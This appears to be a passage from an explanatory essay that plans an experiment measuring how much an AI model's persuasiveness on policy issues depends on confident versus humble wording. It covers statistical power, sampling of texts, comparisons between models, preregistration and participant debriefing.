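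Appeals to expert authority did best on average, and metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives did worst. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same kind than between the averages for different kinds. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. A researcher who tested only one of these issues would have drawn the wrong conclusion about country comparisons in general.

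Each argument appeared in only about 79 comparisons, far too few to judge it alone. The statistical model pools the arguments to estimate the average for each kind of rhetoric and how much individual arguments vary around it. Pooling is also how 100 base texts with a few readers each can produce a useful answer about tone.

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found similar unpredictability in real campaign ads. They analysed 617 video ads for Democratic candidates, which 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 146 experiments. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 elections, 1.2 points in the lower-level races of 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the average effect.

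Advertisement features that predicted success in one set of elections usually failed to do so in another. The closest to an exception was "pushiness", or how forcefully an advertisement told viewers what to think or do. Pushier advertisements made viewers more favourable to the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes. This is weak evidence of an advantage for confident messages, because nobody randomised pushiness and the people who rated it often disagreed.

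Both studies support using many texts, but they don't show that τ is as large as 0.2. They compared messages with different content, whereas two versions of the same argument share nearly all their content. If the effect of tone varied as much relative to its average as the advertisements' effects did, τ would be 0.08, and ten base texts would give about 73% power. Tierney and colleagues' published data, with 343 originals and their edits, could provide a rough estimate of τ before anyone pays for a new experiment.

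The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn disagrees with the emphasis on large numbers of texts. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), he argues that five to ten well-chosen texts are often enough, because researchers should mainly be concerned with whether each text works for the reason they think it does. One of his examples is an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about whether it is acceptable to reveal somebody's secret. The published average showed a clear effect of whether that person had acted intentionally, but nearly half the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where readers may have wanted to help the person rather than punish them.

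That is a good reason to look at each text, but not to stop at ten. Ten texts might be enough to show that humble phrases can make an argument less persuasive, but they are too few to measure the size of that effect across the arguments a model writes. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects could take more than 100 items.

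Simonsohn also recommends plotting each text's effect next to the spread that chance would produce. This comparison is essential here because, with 20 readings of each version, the difference for a single text has a standard error of nearly five points. A few texts would therefore show gaps of ten points or more even if tone had no effect.

### Planning for attitudes instead of ratings

The figure of 882 readers applies to ratings, but this experiment's main outcome is the change in readers' own support. Blumenau and Lauderdale provide some evidence that ratings predict such changes. They paired their highest-rated arguments on one side of an issue with their lowest-rated ones on the other, and asked 6,600 new people whether they were for or against the policy. Swapping which side had the strong arguments changed support by up to 19 points, and the change was larger on issues where the ratings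 had predicted a larger one. However, they compared the best and worst of many different arguments rather than two versions of the same argument.

A drop of 0.16 is about 0.13 standard deviations of the ratings. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the equivalent drop would be 3.3 points. That is more than half of the 5.8 points by which a whole AI-written message moved attitudes in the 2024 experiment, and three phrases are unlikely to have that large an effect. A safer assumption for planning is a loss of 1.5 points, about a quarter of a message's effect.

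Attitudes are easier to measure precisely because the researchers can adjust for each reader's first answer. Gallegos and colleagues' 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 points after this adjustment. If the effect of tone also varies across texts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment with 100 base texts needs about 1,700 readings of each version for 80% power.

Two readings by one person give slightly less information than two readings by different people. If a reader's two answers have a correlation of 0.1 after the adjustment, each group needs 1,700 × 1.1/2 = 935 people. With 1,000 per group, the power is about 82%, and the 95% interval around the feature effect is about ±1 point.

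Even at this size, the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of half a point. For the ratings, the same sample would have more than 90% power if the effect were 0.16 again.

### How much a model depends on its tone

Suppose that support in each group ends up at these levels, after adjusting for readers' first answers:

| Group | Average support | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 50.0 | – |
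| Humble version | 54.4 | 4.4 |
| Confident version | 55.8 | 5.8 |
| Original | 56.0 | 6.0 |

The feature effect of humble wording is 4.4 − 5.8 = −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to −0.4. A developer or safety evaluator may be more interested in how much persuasive effect the model would lose if it sounded humble:

Dependence on tone = (original − control) − (humble − control)

The loss from the change of tone is 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6 points. The control group's average cancels out of this subtraction, but we need it to calculate the model's whole effect of 6.0 points. The loss is 1.6/6.0, or about 27%, of that effect, with a wide interval of roughly 11% to 42%. The other 73% would remain.

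The originals are also about 12 words shorter than the humble versions. If longer arguments are slightly more persuasive, the true effect of tone is a little larger than 1.6 points. The confident and humble versions are the same length, so comparing them avoids this problem.

To compare two models, the researchers have to make pairs from each model's own arguments. Suppose a second model already fills its arguments with phrases like "I think". With invented effects against control, the comparison might be:

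| Model | Humble | Original | Confident | Feature effect | Dependence on tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, usually sounds sure | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| B, usually hedges | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 | −1.4 | 0.1 |

Readers respond to the phrases in the same way in both cases, but telling model B to hedge would change little because it already sounds humble. Applying model A's result to model B would greatly overstate the benefit. The feature effects could also differ. If B gave more evidence, for example, its readers might pay less attention to the hedges.

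Both models should write about the same 100 issues, and the researchers should assign readers to the models at random. One control group can serve both. Comparing the models still takes many readers, because the estimated effect of tone has its own error for each model. Detecting a one-point difference between the two effects with 80% power would take about 6,000 readers for each model's originals and another 6,000 for its humble versions.

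### Preregistration and debriefing

The researchers should publish their plan before collecting data. It should name one main comparison, between the humble and confident versions' effects on attitudes, so that they can't pick the most favourable of several outcomes afterwards. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) preregistered its second study in detail, specifying the exact outcome (belief after the conversation minus belief before, coded in the direction of persuasion) and every term in the regression.

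A useful variation comes from the same study, in which people who scored below 40 on an issue got an AI that tried to raise their score, and people who scored above 60 got one that tried to lower it. This leaves room for everyone's score to change and tests persuasion on people who disagree, which the experiment by Tierney and colleagues could not do. It would require arguments on both sides of every issue, for a total of 200 base texts. With only 100, the plan should at least include reporting separate results for readers who initially disagreed with the text.

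The plan should also cover how to handle people who drop out. Attention checks belong before random assignment, so that excluding people who fail them can't make the groups different. The 2024 experiment did this and then lost only 0.52% of its participants. The conversation experiments lost between 1.7% and 3.5%, and there was some sign that the losses differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, replacing each missing answer with the person's answer from before the conversation, and the researchers here can do the same.

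After the last question, the researchers should tell readers that an AI wrote the arguments and that they changed its tone. They should also correct any false claims the readers saw and show them a short argument for the other side. This debriefing matters because the effects can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on people's opinions remained a month after the conversation. Researchers who want to know whether the effect of tone lasts as long would have to delay the full debriefing until the follow-up survey, so they should use only arguments whose factual claims they have verified.
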